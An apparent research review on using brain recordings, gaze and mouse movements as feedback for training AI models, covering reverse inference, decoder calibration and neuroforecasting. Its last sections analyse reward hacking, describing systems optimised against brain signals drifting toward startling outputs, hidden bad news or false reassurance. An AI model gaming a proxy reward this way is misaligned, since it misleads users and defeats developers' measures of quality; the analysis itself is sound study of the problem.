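The gain over text alone, from 79.3% to 82.9% accuracy, is the fair measure of EEG's contribution. The gap between EEG and noise is larger, at 7.5 percentage points, only because the noise made the decoder worse, presumably by giving it hundreds of meaningless numbers to fit. By the earlier formula for random errors, replacing one clean label takes 2.9 labels at 79.3% accuracy and 2.3 at 82.9%, so EEG would save about one label in five. That saving is too small to justify recording a reader's EEG, since the text-only labels need no reader.

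Harada and Oseki then used the labels to train GPT-2-large, a small model by current standards, to write more positive reviews, using direct preference optimization. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the trained model won more often than the untrained one and did about as well as versions trained on human ratings or on the text-only decoder's labels. To make the comparison fair, they trained all three versions on the same 506 pairs. Those pairs came from only a few dozen sentences, with each of 22 positive sentences paired with 23 others, so they contain much less information than 506 independent judgements would.

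The result shows that the normal training process still works with EEG-informed labels, but not that the EEG improved GPT-2, since the text-only labels worked about as well. The labels also may not reflect preference, because the correct answers came from the sentiment labels of the original review dataset, and a reader can recognise praise for a film without liking the film or the sentence. As training continued, GPT-2 began to turn even negative openings into praise, which would annoy a user who wanted a critical review.

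Eye movements may also account for some of the gain. The EEG features covered the time that the reader's gaze rested on each word, and eye movements produce voltages at the scalp. Adding random noise doesn't test for this, but giving a decoder text and eye-tracking data would, and the dataset already includes the eye tracking.

### Beating noise without beating the reward model

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to ordinary preference training. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers from vision-language models while wearing EEG caps. The answers came from *VLFeedback* (2024), a large dataset originally rated by AI systems, so the researchers could compare the brain data with both human and AI preferences.

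The EEG appeared to contain some information about preference, and it matched the participants' own choices better than it matched the AI's ratings. This is encouraging because a decoder that detected only answer quality might match both about equally. Real EEG also consistently beat random noise. But combining it with existing reward models worked no better than using the reward models alone.

These findings are compatible. Adding noise can make a model worse, as it did for Harada and Oseki, so a model with EEG can outperform one with noise without outperforming the original. A weak signal can also contain real information without changing any decisions. Suppose a reward model is right 70% of the time on every pair, and an EEG decoder is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the reward model is always more likely to be right, so adding the EEG decoder can't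 raise accuracy above 70%.

EEG could help if the reward model's confidence varied. Suppose the reward model is right on 85% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so it averages 70%. Using an EEG decoder with 60% accuracy for the hard pairs would raise the average to 72.5%. For this to work, the system has to identify the hard pairs, and the decoder has to stay as accurate on them. The second condition is doubtful, because people may also not react strongly to pairs that are hard for a reward model.

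A gain of that size would be hard to detect with 21 people, so the result does not rule out a small benefit, perhaps with better decoders. The study is the most direct test so far of whether EEG improves on feedback developers already have, and it found no improvement.

### Training a model to predict the brain

Another group of experiments uses brain recordings without asking whether the person approved of anything. The developer trains a language model to predict the activity that a text produces in a reader's brain, hoping that the model will come to represent the text more as people do. In its general form, the training minimises

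error on the main task + λ × error in predicting brain activity

where λ sets the weight of the brain data. This treats the scan as something to imitate. A neural label treats it as a verdict.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this with moral judgement in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI recordings of people who had read short scenarios about harmful, offensive or neutral actions and rated them from 1 to 4. They trained four older language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to judge everyday moral scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, or to do both. They then measured accuracy on ETHICS and a "brain score", the correlation between real brain activity and activity predicted from the model's internal state.

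| Model | Accuracy, trained on ETHICS | Accuracy, trained on ETHICS and fMRI | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% | not reported | not reported |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The fMRI data produced no consistent gain in either measure. The differences in accuracy mean little, even DeBERTa's 11-point drop, because its ETHICS-only average comes from three training runs with widely varying results. The brain scores barely changed. Karpov and colleagues included visual regions as a control, expecting no improvement there, but the models predicted activity in the moral and social regions no better than in the visual ones.

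A failure with small, old models and a limited set of scans doesn't rule out the idea, and Karpov and colleagues call for more data. But the method discards the participants' ratings of how wrong each action was, which are direct moral labels and the most useful part of the recording session. The scans mix that judgement with reading, imagining the scene and everything else the brain was doing. Gherman and Zander's near-chance results on moral agreement suggest that the judgement would be no easier to isolate in single EEG responses.

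Training models to predict brain activity has worked better for speech. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that speech models fine-tuned on fMRI got better at tasks that depend on meaning. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training on several listeners at once improved the match with brain activity by up to 50%, cut the data needed from a new listener to a fifth, and again improved performance on tasks involving meaning. Speech models start out with more information about sound than about meaning, so the brain's response to a story may supply information they lack, while text models have less to gain.

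In the newest attempt, *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) compared language models with fMRI scans of people solving deductive problems. They then shifted the models' internal states in directions derived from both the models and the scans, and report that the brain signals directly improved the models. If that holds across models, brain data can help with more than speech. But people can reason correctly to conclusions they dislike, so making a model reason more like people doesn't by itself teach it what they want.

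### Mouse movements as feedback

Brain recordings also compete with other implicit signals. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) finds that where people look partly predicts which of two generated images they prefer and how sure they are. An eye tracker is much easier to use than an EEG cap, and a webcam or mouse is easier still.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested mouse and gaze signals with chatbot answers. Fifty-nine online workers chose topics that interested them, asked questions, and rated the answers. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and picked one.

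The answers came from capable models and the workers weren't experts, so the choices were hard to predict from the text. Reward models given only the question and answers reached about 55% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better. Chang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on features such as how long a person spent on each answer and how far they read. They used each set of predictions to train eight small language models by direct preference optimization. The gains below are on a ten-point quality scale judged by GPT-4.1 mini, with standard errors of about 0.05.

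| Source of the training labels | Accuracy | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' own choices | not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |

The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test cases. When they used every feature instead, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data still seems to add information beyond the text, particularly for long answers, where people have to scroll.

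The classifier gave a confidence with each prediction, so training could put more weight on the confident ones. The workers' own choices came without a confidence, so Chang and colleagues trained on them with a different method. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are a better measure of people's preferences than their own choices. The most accurate labels also didn't produce the best models, perhaps because the webcam data was noisy. Time spent reading is an imperfect sign of approval, since people also linger over answers that are confusing or outrageous.

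The 61% accuracy is far below the 81% that Zhang and colleagues got from EEG, but the tasks were very different. Telling whether a picture contains seven ice cubes is easier than predicting which of two competent explanations someone will prefer. To compare the signals, a developer would need EEG, gaze and mouse movements recorded from the same people judging the same outputs, and no one has yet collected such data.

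EEG may turn out to be more accurate than mouse movements, but mouse movements are cheaper to collect. Labels inferred from them are 61% accurate, so if the errors are random, about 22 are worth one clean label. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If 100 answers get two ratings, the mouse movements on those same answers would be worth four or five more, with no extra work for users. Collecting them without asking would invade users' privacy, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge.

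Like an EEG decoder, their classifier needs a recording of someone reading each answer, so it can't score new answers by itself as an ordinary reward model can. Every further round of training therefore needs people to read the new answers. A company with millions of users gets both the readers and their mouse movements from ordinary use of its product, but to record EEG it would have to persuade those users to wear a cap.

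## Does a decoded brain pattern express a judgement?

A decoder labels someone "dissatisfied" when their recording resembles recordings that had the same label during calibration. To treat that label as the person's verdict on an AI system's output, a developer has to infer a mental state from the brain activity and then a judgement about the output from the mental state, and either inference can be wrong.

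### From brain activity to a mental state

Most imaging experiments give people a task and record the brain activity that follows. Reverse inference goes the other way and concludes from the activity that a particular mental state is present. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence this provides:

P(state | pattern) = P(pattern | state) × P(state) / P(pattern)

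Suppose people disapprove of 20% of outputs, and a brain pattern appears in 80% of those cases and 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 outputs, the pattern then appears for 160 that people disapprove of and 320 that they don't. Seeing the pattern therefore raises the probability of disapproval only from 20% to 33%.

Poor selectivity limits the inference here, because the pattern also appears in many people who don't disapprove. The table shows how the probability of disapproval changes if the pattern is rarer among those people but still appears in 80% of cases of disapproval.

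| Share of outputs people disapprove of | Pattern in 40% of other cases | Pattern in 5% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |

A single brain region rarely responds to only one mental process. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of the amygdala, which responds reliably to fearful faces but also to learning, surprise and attention. The same problem affects fNIRS. Moral disapproval is no easier to locate. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral judgement, points out that many brain areas contribute to such judgement and none is devoted to it.

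Poldrack used a database of 749 published papers to test a better-known link, between language and Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. Calzavarini and Cevolani report in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that activity in this area made the odds that a task involved language 2.3 times as high. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 70%, which Poldrack considered fairly weak evidence.

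None of these numbers is a fixed property of the brain. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the starting probability of a mental state depends on the task. The 40% does too, because the "other cases" include people in different mental states. Suppose the pattern appears in 20% of calm viewers and 60% of surprised ones. If the two groups are equally common, the average is 40%. If an AI system surprises 90% of the people who don't disapprove, the average rises to 56%, and only 26% of the people who show the pattern disapprove, even though nothing about disapproval itself has changed.

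Calzavarini and Cevolani describe a dispute that shows how easily these quantities get confused. NeuroSynth is an online tool that collects results from more than 14,000 imaging studies and estimates which mental processes go with activity at each point in the brain. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used it to argue that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is a sign of pain. Holroyd and Coles placed the source of the feedback-related negativity close to this region, so a developer might just as easily read activity there as a sign of a bad outcome.

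Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that they had mainly compared pain with just three other groups of terms. They had also ranked the explanations by Z-scores, which measure confidence that an association exists, rather than by how probable each explanation was. NeuroSynth also sets the starting probability of every process to 50% by default, although pain appears in only 3.5% of the studies. If some activity were twice as common in pain studies as in others, the default would put the probability of pain at 67%, while starting from 3.5% would put it at 7%. Yarkoni added that how often researchers study pain doesn't show how often people feel it, so neither starting point is clearly right.

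### Can better comparisons or patterns fix this?

The philosopher Edouard Machery defended reverse inference in 2014 by changing the question. Instead of asking how probable disapproval is, a researcher can ask whether the pattern favours disapproval over one named alternative. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, state the test as a ratio:

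P(pattern | first state) / P(pattern | second state)

Suppose the pattern appears in 80% of cases of disapproval, 40% of cases of boredom and 80% of cases of surprise. The pattern would then be evidence for disapproval over boredom, by a ratio of two to one, but not for disapproval over surprise. Calculating the ratio doesn't require a starting probability, so it avoids the problem with NeuroSynth's defaults.

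This is a sound way to report evidence, and it requires researchers to name the alternatives. But a system deciding whether to withdraw an answer must estimate how likely disapproval is, which requires the starting probability.

Another reply is to look for something more selective than a single region. McCaffrey and Machery suggest that networks of regions, or patterns of activity within them, may be far more selective, though they acknowledge the worry that networks also serve many functions. Chang and colleagues' pattern for negative emotion could distinguish it from pain, which shows that this can work, at least for the alternatives they tested. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* warns that a decoder trained within one study may capture only that study's task, and recommends decoding across many studies to find which mental processes a pattern goes with. A calibration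 set for neural labels would therefore need boring, confusing, frightening and surprising outputs that people don't disapprove of.

Calzavarini and Cevolani suggest a more modest use. They distinguish strong reverse inference, in which a researcher accepts a conclusion about someone's mental state, from weak reverse inference, in which the researcher only picks a hypothesis worth testing. A chatbot could use a brain signal in the weak sense by asking "Was something wrong with that answer?" when the decoder's score is high. A one-in-three chance of disapproval may justify asking, but it would be a poor reason to change the answer.

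### Does the brain use what the decoder finds?

Even accurate decoding may not reveal the brain's own judgement. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that much of this research relies on a false assumption, which they call the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence of what the pattern represents.

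A decoder observes the brain from outside and can use any regularity in the recording, including ones that have no effect on the rest of the brain. Similarly, someone can tell fairly reliably from an electricity meter whether anyone is home, although the people in the house don't use the meter to find out.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates a related mistake with numbers. A binary system stores six as 110, without using decimal digits. Yet in a simulation, the researchers could decode binary representations from the numbers' decimal features, because each binary number corresponds to one decimal number. Successful decoding therefore didn't show which system was in use. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' decoder may have predicted snack choices partly from attention, which tends to accompany value but isn't the same thing.

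This may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict button presses, but it does matter if the developer claims to have found an evaluation that was already in the brain and that the press merely expressed. Better evidence for that claim would be, for example, that people choose faster and more consistently when the decoded signal is strong, even among outputs of similar quality. Evidence that changing the signal through brain stimulation also changes the choice would be stronger still.

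### The calibration dilemma

Developers train many decoders to predict people's reports. If the reports are accurate, developers can use them instead of a decoder, and if not, it is unclear why anyone should trust a decoder trained to predict them.

Despite the dilemma, a decoder could in principle be more accurate than its labels. Random mistakes in button presses partly cancel out, so the decoder could learn the preference behind them, but we can't tell from calibration data whether it has. The table compares two imaginary decoders, assuming people press the button that matches their real preference 80% of the time. One decoder copies the presses with random errors. The other follows the real preference and makes its mistakes independently of the person's.

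| | Copies the presses | Follows the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the press | 74% | 74% |
| Matches the real preference | 64% | 90% |
| Is right when it disagrees with the press | 20% | 69% |

A developer can observe only the first row, which is the same for both decoders. Overruling the press would be a serious mistake with one decoder and an improvement with the other.

Systematic errors in the presses, such as a habit of favouring polite answers, pass straight into either kind of training.

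A developer could calibrate the decoder where people have no reason to misreport their opinions, such as on holiday photographs, and then use it where they do, such as on reactions to political answers. This works only if approval produces the same brain response in both settings, and the attempt to move a decoder from cursor movements to conversation gives little reason to assume that it does.

Training a decoder on labels that don't come from people's reports still leaves open whether its output expresses a judgement. Kim's decoder learned from a robot's actual errors, so when its output conflicts with a viewer's report, the robot's record can show which was right. But the record can't show whether the viewer minded the error. Donoso's proposal to use activity in valuation regions directly needs no labels from the person, but it relies on reverse inference, which means inferring a mental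 state from activity in those regions.

### Looking for a tie-breaker

A developer choosing between a report and a decoder needs a third measure independent of both, and people's later choices are the obvious candidate. People could rate an output during a brain recording and then decide, a week later, whether to keep or use it. The developer would count only the cases where the rating and the decoder disagreed. If the later choices matched people's real preferences, they would agree with the decoder that copies button presses in 20 of 100 such cases, and with the decoder that follows preferences in about 69.

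The existing evidence mostly favours reports. In the main experiment of *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), 30 people in an fMRI scanner saw a picture and short description of each of 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, then decided whether to fund it. Each person had $5 for this, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. Afterwards, people rated how much they liked each project, how likely they thought it was to succeed and how it had made them feel.

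The ratings predicted people's own funding decisions with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for activity in selected brain regions. Combining the two gave 85.7%, so adding brain activity did not improve on the ratings alone. The comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because people gave them after deciding and may have adjusted them to fit their decisions. In their snack experiment, Smith and colleagues predicted choices that people had not yet made, but with modest accuracy and no ratings for comparison.

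Later choices aren't a perfect standard either. People may repeat their first answer to be consistent, or choose badly twice for the same reason. Regret seems to avoid these problems because it is a person's own judgement of an earlier choice, but it also depends on what happened after that choice. Someone who follows investment advice that was sensible at the time may regret it if they lose money. Regret is most useful when people have learned nothing new since choosing, such as when they regret spending an evening on videos they didn't want to watch.

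The behaviour of large groups is another possible tie-breaker, and it has produced the strongest case for brain data.

### Forecasting what other people will choose

Neuroforecasting uses brain activity in a small group to predict what a different, larger group will do. After the 36 funding campaigns had ended, half of them having reached their target, Genevsky and colleagues compared how well the laboratory data could forecast the results. They repeated the experiment with 32 new participants and another 36 projects, 14 of which succeeded.

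| Basis of the forecast | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Both | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| Always predicting the commoner result (calculated) | 50.0% | 61.1% |

The people in the scanner knew which projects they would fund, but their answers barely predicted how the projects did in the market. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was somewhat predictive. Adding the participants' ratings and choices to the brain data made the forecasts slightly worse. In the first study, using activity from the whole brain raised accuracy to 67%, or 24 of the 36 projects.

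This result is surprising but small. In the second study, 22 of 36 projects failed, so unless the researchers balanced successes and failures for the test, always predicting failure would have done as well as the brain data. In the first study, the type of picture was a simpler predictor. Projects succeeded 83% of the time when their picture showed a face, 50% when it showed text, and 17% when it showed a place. Predicting from picture type alone would have been right for 26 of 36 projects (72%), although nobody knew that rule in advance. The regression models are better evidence, because they accounted for picture type and still linked accumbens activity to funding in both studies.

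Genevsky and colleagues explain the result by dividing a choice into stages. An early emotional response comes first, and people then combine it with personal considerations such as cost and past experience. A later paper, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, expresses this as

U = V_shared + V_personal

where U is the value of an option to one person. Averaging the choices of 30 people reduces the personal part if their tastes are unrelated. If they are all students with similar tastes, averaging leaves those tastes in and biases the forecast. A brain signal that mostly reflects the shared part should suffer less from this.

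To test the idea, the 2025 study used existing scans from the crowdfunding research and from an experiment with 32 online videos. It also asked 2,956 new people online about the film projects and 992 about the videos, and sorted them by how closely they matched the people scanned in age, education and other characteristics. The table shows how much of the variation in the online groups' choices each kind of laboratory data explained.

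| Online group | Laboratory choices | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Films, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% |
| Films, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% |

The brain-based forecasts remained accurate in groups quite unlike the people scanned. Choices made in the laboratory were significant predictors only for films, and only in the quarter most similar to the people scanned. Responses to the same items were also significantly alike from person to person in the nucleus accumbens, but not in the medial prefrontal cortex. Resampling suggested that about 14 participants were enough for the film forecasts and 23 for the video forecasts.

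However, the new online choices were a poor proxy for real markets. Their correlation with the original outcomes was 0.12 for the films and 0.24 for the videos, and neither was significant. The study therefore shows that brain activity in one group can forecast another group's answers, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence about what people do with their own money.

Studies of other markets have had mixed success:

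- van Brussel, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance*, scanned 34 professional investors as they studied 44 anonymous companies. The investors couldn't predict which stocks would beat their sector over the next year, but their accumbens activity was higher for the ones that did.
- Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, found that accumbens activity forecast the direction of stock prices in one experiment, while activity in the anterior insula forecast reversals. Their abstract reports only the insula result as holding in a second, preregistered experiment.
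- Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023), in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, scanned 22 people looking at 78 restaurant dishes and compared the responses with a year of sales. The correlation was 0.28 in a part of the ventral striatum that they had located from the participants' own preferences. In two locations taken from earlier research, it was 0.20 and 0.15, and neither was significant.

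The changing locations are a concern because researchers who can choose among several regions, time windows and outcomes have many chances to find a relationship by luck. Preregistered tests with a fixed region should therefore count most. In the restaurant study, survey answers predicted sales about as well as brain activity did. Price, weight, choices and survey answers together explained 28% of the variation in sales, and adding brain activity raised this to 33%.

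Even if the forecasts are real, they don't show whether to believe a person's report or the same person's brain activity when the two disagree. Someone whose accumbens responds to a film but who declines to fund it hasn't necessarily misreported anything, since they may find the film appealing and still prefer to keep the $5. If strangers later fund the film, that shows the signal can help predict strangers' choices. In Kislov and colleagues' experiment, the brain activity that was associated with sales had no significant relationship with the scanned people's own choices.

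Neuroforecasting may help a developer predict which of two images will be more popular, but an assistant that learns from one user needs information about that user's own preferences, which these forecasts leave out.

### Reacting and judging

Someone who judges an answer to be bad has a view about that answer, applies some standard to it, and can usually be asked why. A reaction need not involve any of this.

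A woman might ask a chatbot how likely her father's cancer is to return and get an accurate, clear and kind answer that is bad news. A decoder calibrated on negative emotion would give a high score because the news upsets her, even though she would rate the answer "good".

The decoder has correctly detected that she is distressed, but the score doesn't show what she is distressed about. It could be her father's illness, the chatbot's wording, a memory of a hospital visit, or the tight cap on her head. Software can match a response to the moment when a sentence appeared, but she read about the illness and saw the chatbot's wording at the same moment. She also doesn't judge answers by whether they distress her. If the chatbot had falsely reassured her, she might have felt much better, and a reward based on her feelings would have ranked the false answer higher. On reflection she would reject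 that ranking, as most people in her position probably would.

An experiment could separate judgement from mood by having people read accurate and inaccurate answers about both good and bad news, knowing which answers are accurate. If readers care about accuracy, a decoder that detects their judgement should score accurate answers higher for both kinds of news, while one that detects their mood will score answers according to whether the news is good or bad. The experiment would need people to care about the news, which makes it harder to run ethically than a test with cursor movements.

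Positive reactions are just as ambiguous. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. In his research, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum no longer sought food and would have starved, yet they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson use the distinction to explain addiction, in which people can want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

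The ventral striatum is involved in both motivation and pleasure, and Kislov and colleagues cite work suggesting that different parts of it handle each. They read their own result as evidence about anticipation. That fits the outcomes neuroforecasting researchers usually try to predict, such as purchases, clicks and time spent watching. These outcomes measure what people pursue, but don't show whether they enjoyed it or were glad afterwards to have bought or watched it.

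Approval can differ from both wanting and enjoying. A person may want to read celebrity gossip, enjoy it, and still think that a news assistant shouldn't offer it to them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people as having desires about their desires, like a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. A reward signal from the brain could capture the desire for the cigarette but miss the wish not to want it. It might be possible to decode that wish too, but researchers would first have to ask people about such wishes to get data for training the decoder.

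Feelings can also be good evidence. A reader's unease may be the first sign of a mistake they can't yet put into words, and they may endorse the reaction after thinking about it. The woman with the accurate answer would not endorse hers. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask readers what they think of their reactions, because the recording doesn't show this.

### Can brain data settle what people want?

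Economists have argued about the same question for two decades. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer argue that brain data has no bearing on standard economic models, which describe choices. In these models, preferring tea to coffee means choosing tea when either is available. Brain scans can't refute the models because they make no claims about how the brain reaches that decision. A scan also can't show that the person would be better off with coffee, because this tradition defines welfare by choice as well. On this view, if a user picks one answer while their reward regions respond more to the other, the brain response doesn't contradict the choice.

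This position is consistent, but it leaves out the cases that interest developers. Users sometimes choose without knowing enough, by accident or out of habit, and a developer who wants to help them needs a way to tell when this has happened.

In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2009), Bernheim says he thinks enthusiasts have promised too much, but he rejects the argument that brain data is irrelevant in principle, since it might help predict what people would do in situations where nobody has yet observed their choices. He later tried to make such predictions as a co-author of Smith and colleagues' snack experiment. He and Antonio Rangel also proposed that choices remain the standard for deciding what is good for people, but that brain evidence about attention, memory or perception can show that a particular choice deserves less weight.

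In AI feedback, researchers could use EEG to check whether a rater was awake and had noticed the relevant sentence, and then count or discard the rater's answer accordingly. This is more defensible than replacing the answer with a decoded one, because the decoder only has to detect the rater's state. Researchers can test that independently, for instance by asking the rater what the sentence said.

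Kahneman's work gives brain data its most ambitious role. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin separate decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels while it lasts. Under certain conditions, the total value of an episode is the sum of its moments:

total = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t. A brain signal that tracked u(t) would then be a measure of welfare in its own right, and could show that people choose badly.

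An earlier experiment by Kahneman and others shows why such a measure might be useful. People held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. Suppose the pain was 8 out of 10 for the first minute and 6 for the extra half minute. Multiplying pain by seconds gives a total of 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But people seem to remember an episode by its worst moment and its end, and the average of those two is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one.

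The measurements alone don't show that these people made a mistake. To conclude that, someone has to decide that the total matters more than the memory. That seems reasonable for cold water, where there is little else to care about. It is much less reasonable for the woman's question about her father, because she didn't ask it in order to have a pleasant minute of reading.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the general problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns:

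behaviour = p(R)

R is what the person wants, and p, the planner, is how they turn wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the woman picks the accurate answer over the falsely comforting one. She may want the truth and choose well, want comfort and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three combinations of p and R predict the same choice.

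Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simpler theories does not, in general, rule out the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Reversing both the want and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the absurd explanation is nearly as simple as the sensible one. To rule it out, an observer needs what they call a normative assumption, such as that people usually choose what they want, or that what people say calmly about their wants is mostly true.

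Brain data could help the observer rule out some explanations. If the recording showed that the woman had carefully compared the two answers, habit would be a much less likely explanation. But a scan that showed distress at the accurate answer would fit both of the others. She might want the truth and accept the distress, or she might want comfort and have chosen wrongly. The scan supports the second explanation only if the observer already assumes that her feelings show what she wants.

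Even with a more detailed recording, someone would still have to decide which of the processes in a person's brain counts as their preference. Developers make that decision when they choose the labels for calibration. Developers who train a decoder on button presses use people's reports as the standard, those who train it on purchases use what people buy, and those who train it on ratings of emotion use how people feel.

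## What happens when an AI system is optimised to produce a brain response?

A decoder's score may track approval well on ordinary outputs but stop tracking it once an AI system is trained to maximise that score. The highest-scoring outputs include good ones, but also some that the decoder scores too highly and some that excite the brain for reasons other than approval. The last two kinds are rare at first, so they barely affect the decoder's measured accuracy, but training can make them common.

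### How a useful score goes wrong

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is easy to adapt to brain signals. Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a startling one (0.4) 2% of the time. The decoder's score is

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × startle

where startle is 1 for the startling answer and 0 for the others. The good answer scores 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36 and the startling one 0.64. Before training the score looks useful, because it ranks good answers above mediocre ones and startling answers hardly ever come up.

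Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model changes the shares like this:

new share ∝ original share × exp(score / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, so a small λ lets training go further.

| Training | Startling answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
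| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little training helps, because good answers replace mediocre ones. Further training replaces the good answers with startling ones. The score rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

A brain response can stop being a good measure once an AI system is optimised to produce it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Explicit ratings have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger one. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), image generators trained on aesthetic or preference scores can drift towards oversaturated colours and extreme contrast. Replacing ratings with brain recordings wouldn't remove the problem, though it would change which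 flaws training rewards.

### Fooling the decoder or exciting the brain

An image generator rewarded for "satisfied" scores might produce very bright images that make people squint, and the decoder might mistake the voltage from their forehead muscles for satisfaction. The generator would then be rewarded without producing the brain response the developer wanted. Better filtering could fix this, and a second decoder trained on different data might expose it.

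Whatever the user asks for, the generator might instead produce pictures that actually raise activity in the ventral striatum, such as a half-opened gift box. Better decoding doesn't solve this, because the decoded brain response is already accurate. It could even make the problem worse by providing a cleaner training signal. Someone has to ask the viewers whether the pictures are any good.

### The highest contrast wins

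In *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) used real-time fMRI to reward a system that chose what people saw. Ten people watched a flickering checkerboard for five seconds at a time, with 11 seconds of rest in between. A learning algorithm set the contrast and flicker speed, and its reward was the response in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. Each person did two runs of about nine minutes, with 35 trials per run.

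All 20 runs settled on maximum contrast. The reported average flicker speed was 18 Hz (flickers per second), give or take 10 Hz, but eleven runs ended at the fastest setting, eight at the slowest and only one in between. For six of the ten people, the two runs ended at different speeds. The results consistently showed that V1 responds to contrast, but they are poor evidence that 18 Hz produced the strongest response in anyone's brain.

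Maximum contrast was a sensible result because the goal was visual activity, which strong contrast produces. It would have been a failure only if a developer had used V1 activity to measure how interesting a picture was. V1 activity might be a tolerable measure for holiday photographs, since people attend more to interesting ones, but the same search would have replaced the photographs with a flickering checkerboard.

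The failure could be harder to spot when the signal measures value or emotion. Ventral striatal activity rises with anticipation, so a system rewarded for increasing this activity might learn to write stories that keep building up to a revelation but never deliver one. A system rewarded for keeping a negative-emotion score low might learn to hide bad news.

A reward based on prediction errors could favour unreliable answers. If a user always gets answers worth 8 out of 10, the error falls to zero. If each answer is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, the user expects about 6, so the errors are +2 and −2. These cancel out only if the brain responds equally strongly to both. In the four-door game, the response to an unexpected miss shifted only about a quarter as much as the response to an unexpected win. At that ratio, one good and one bad answer give a total reward of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while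 two good answers from the reliable system give zero.

Gallitto and colleagues suggest that AI-generated text, video or music could one day treat pain or anxiety in this way. Music meant to relieve pain succeeds if it does so, but a text could relieve anxiety by falsely reassuring the reader.

### A tutor that adapts to engagement

In *NeuroChat*, Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor that adapts to the student's EEG. A headband with four recording electrodes supplies an engagement index:

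engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

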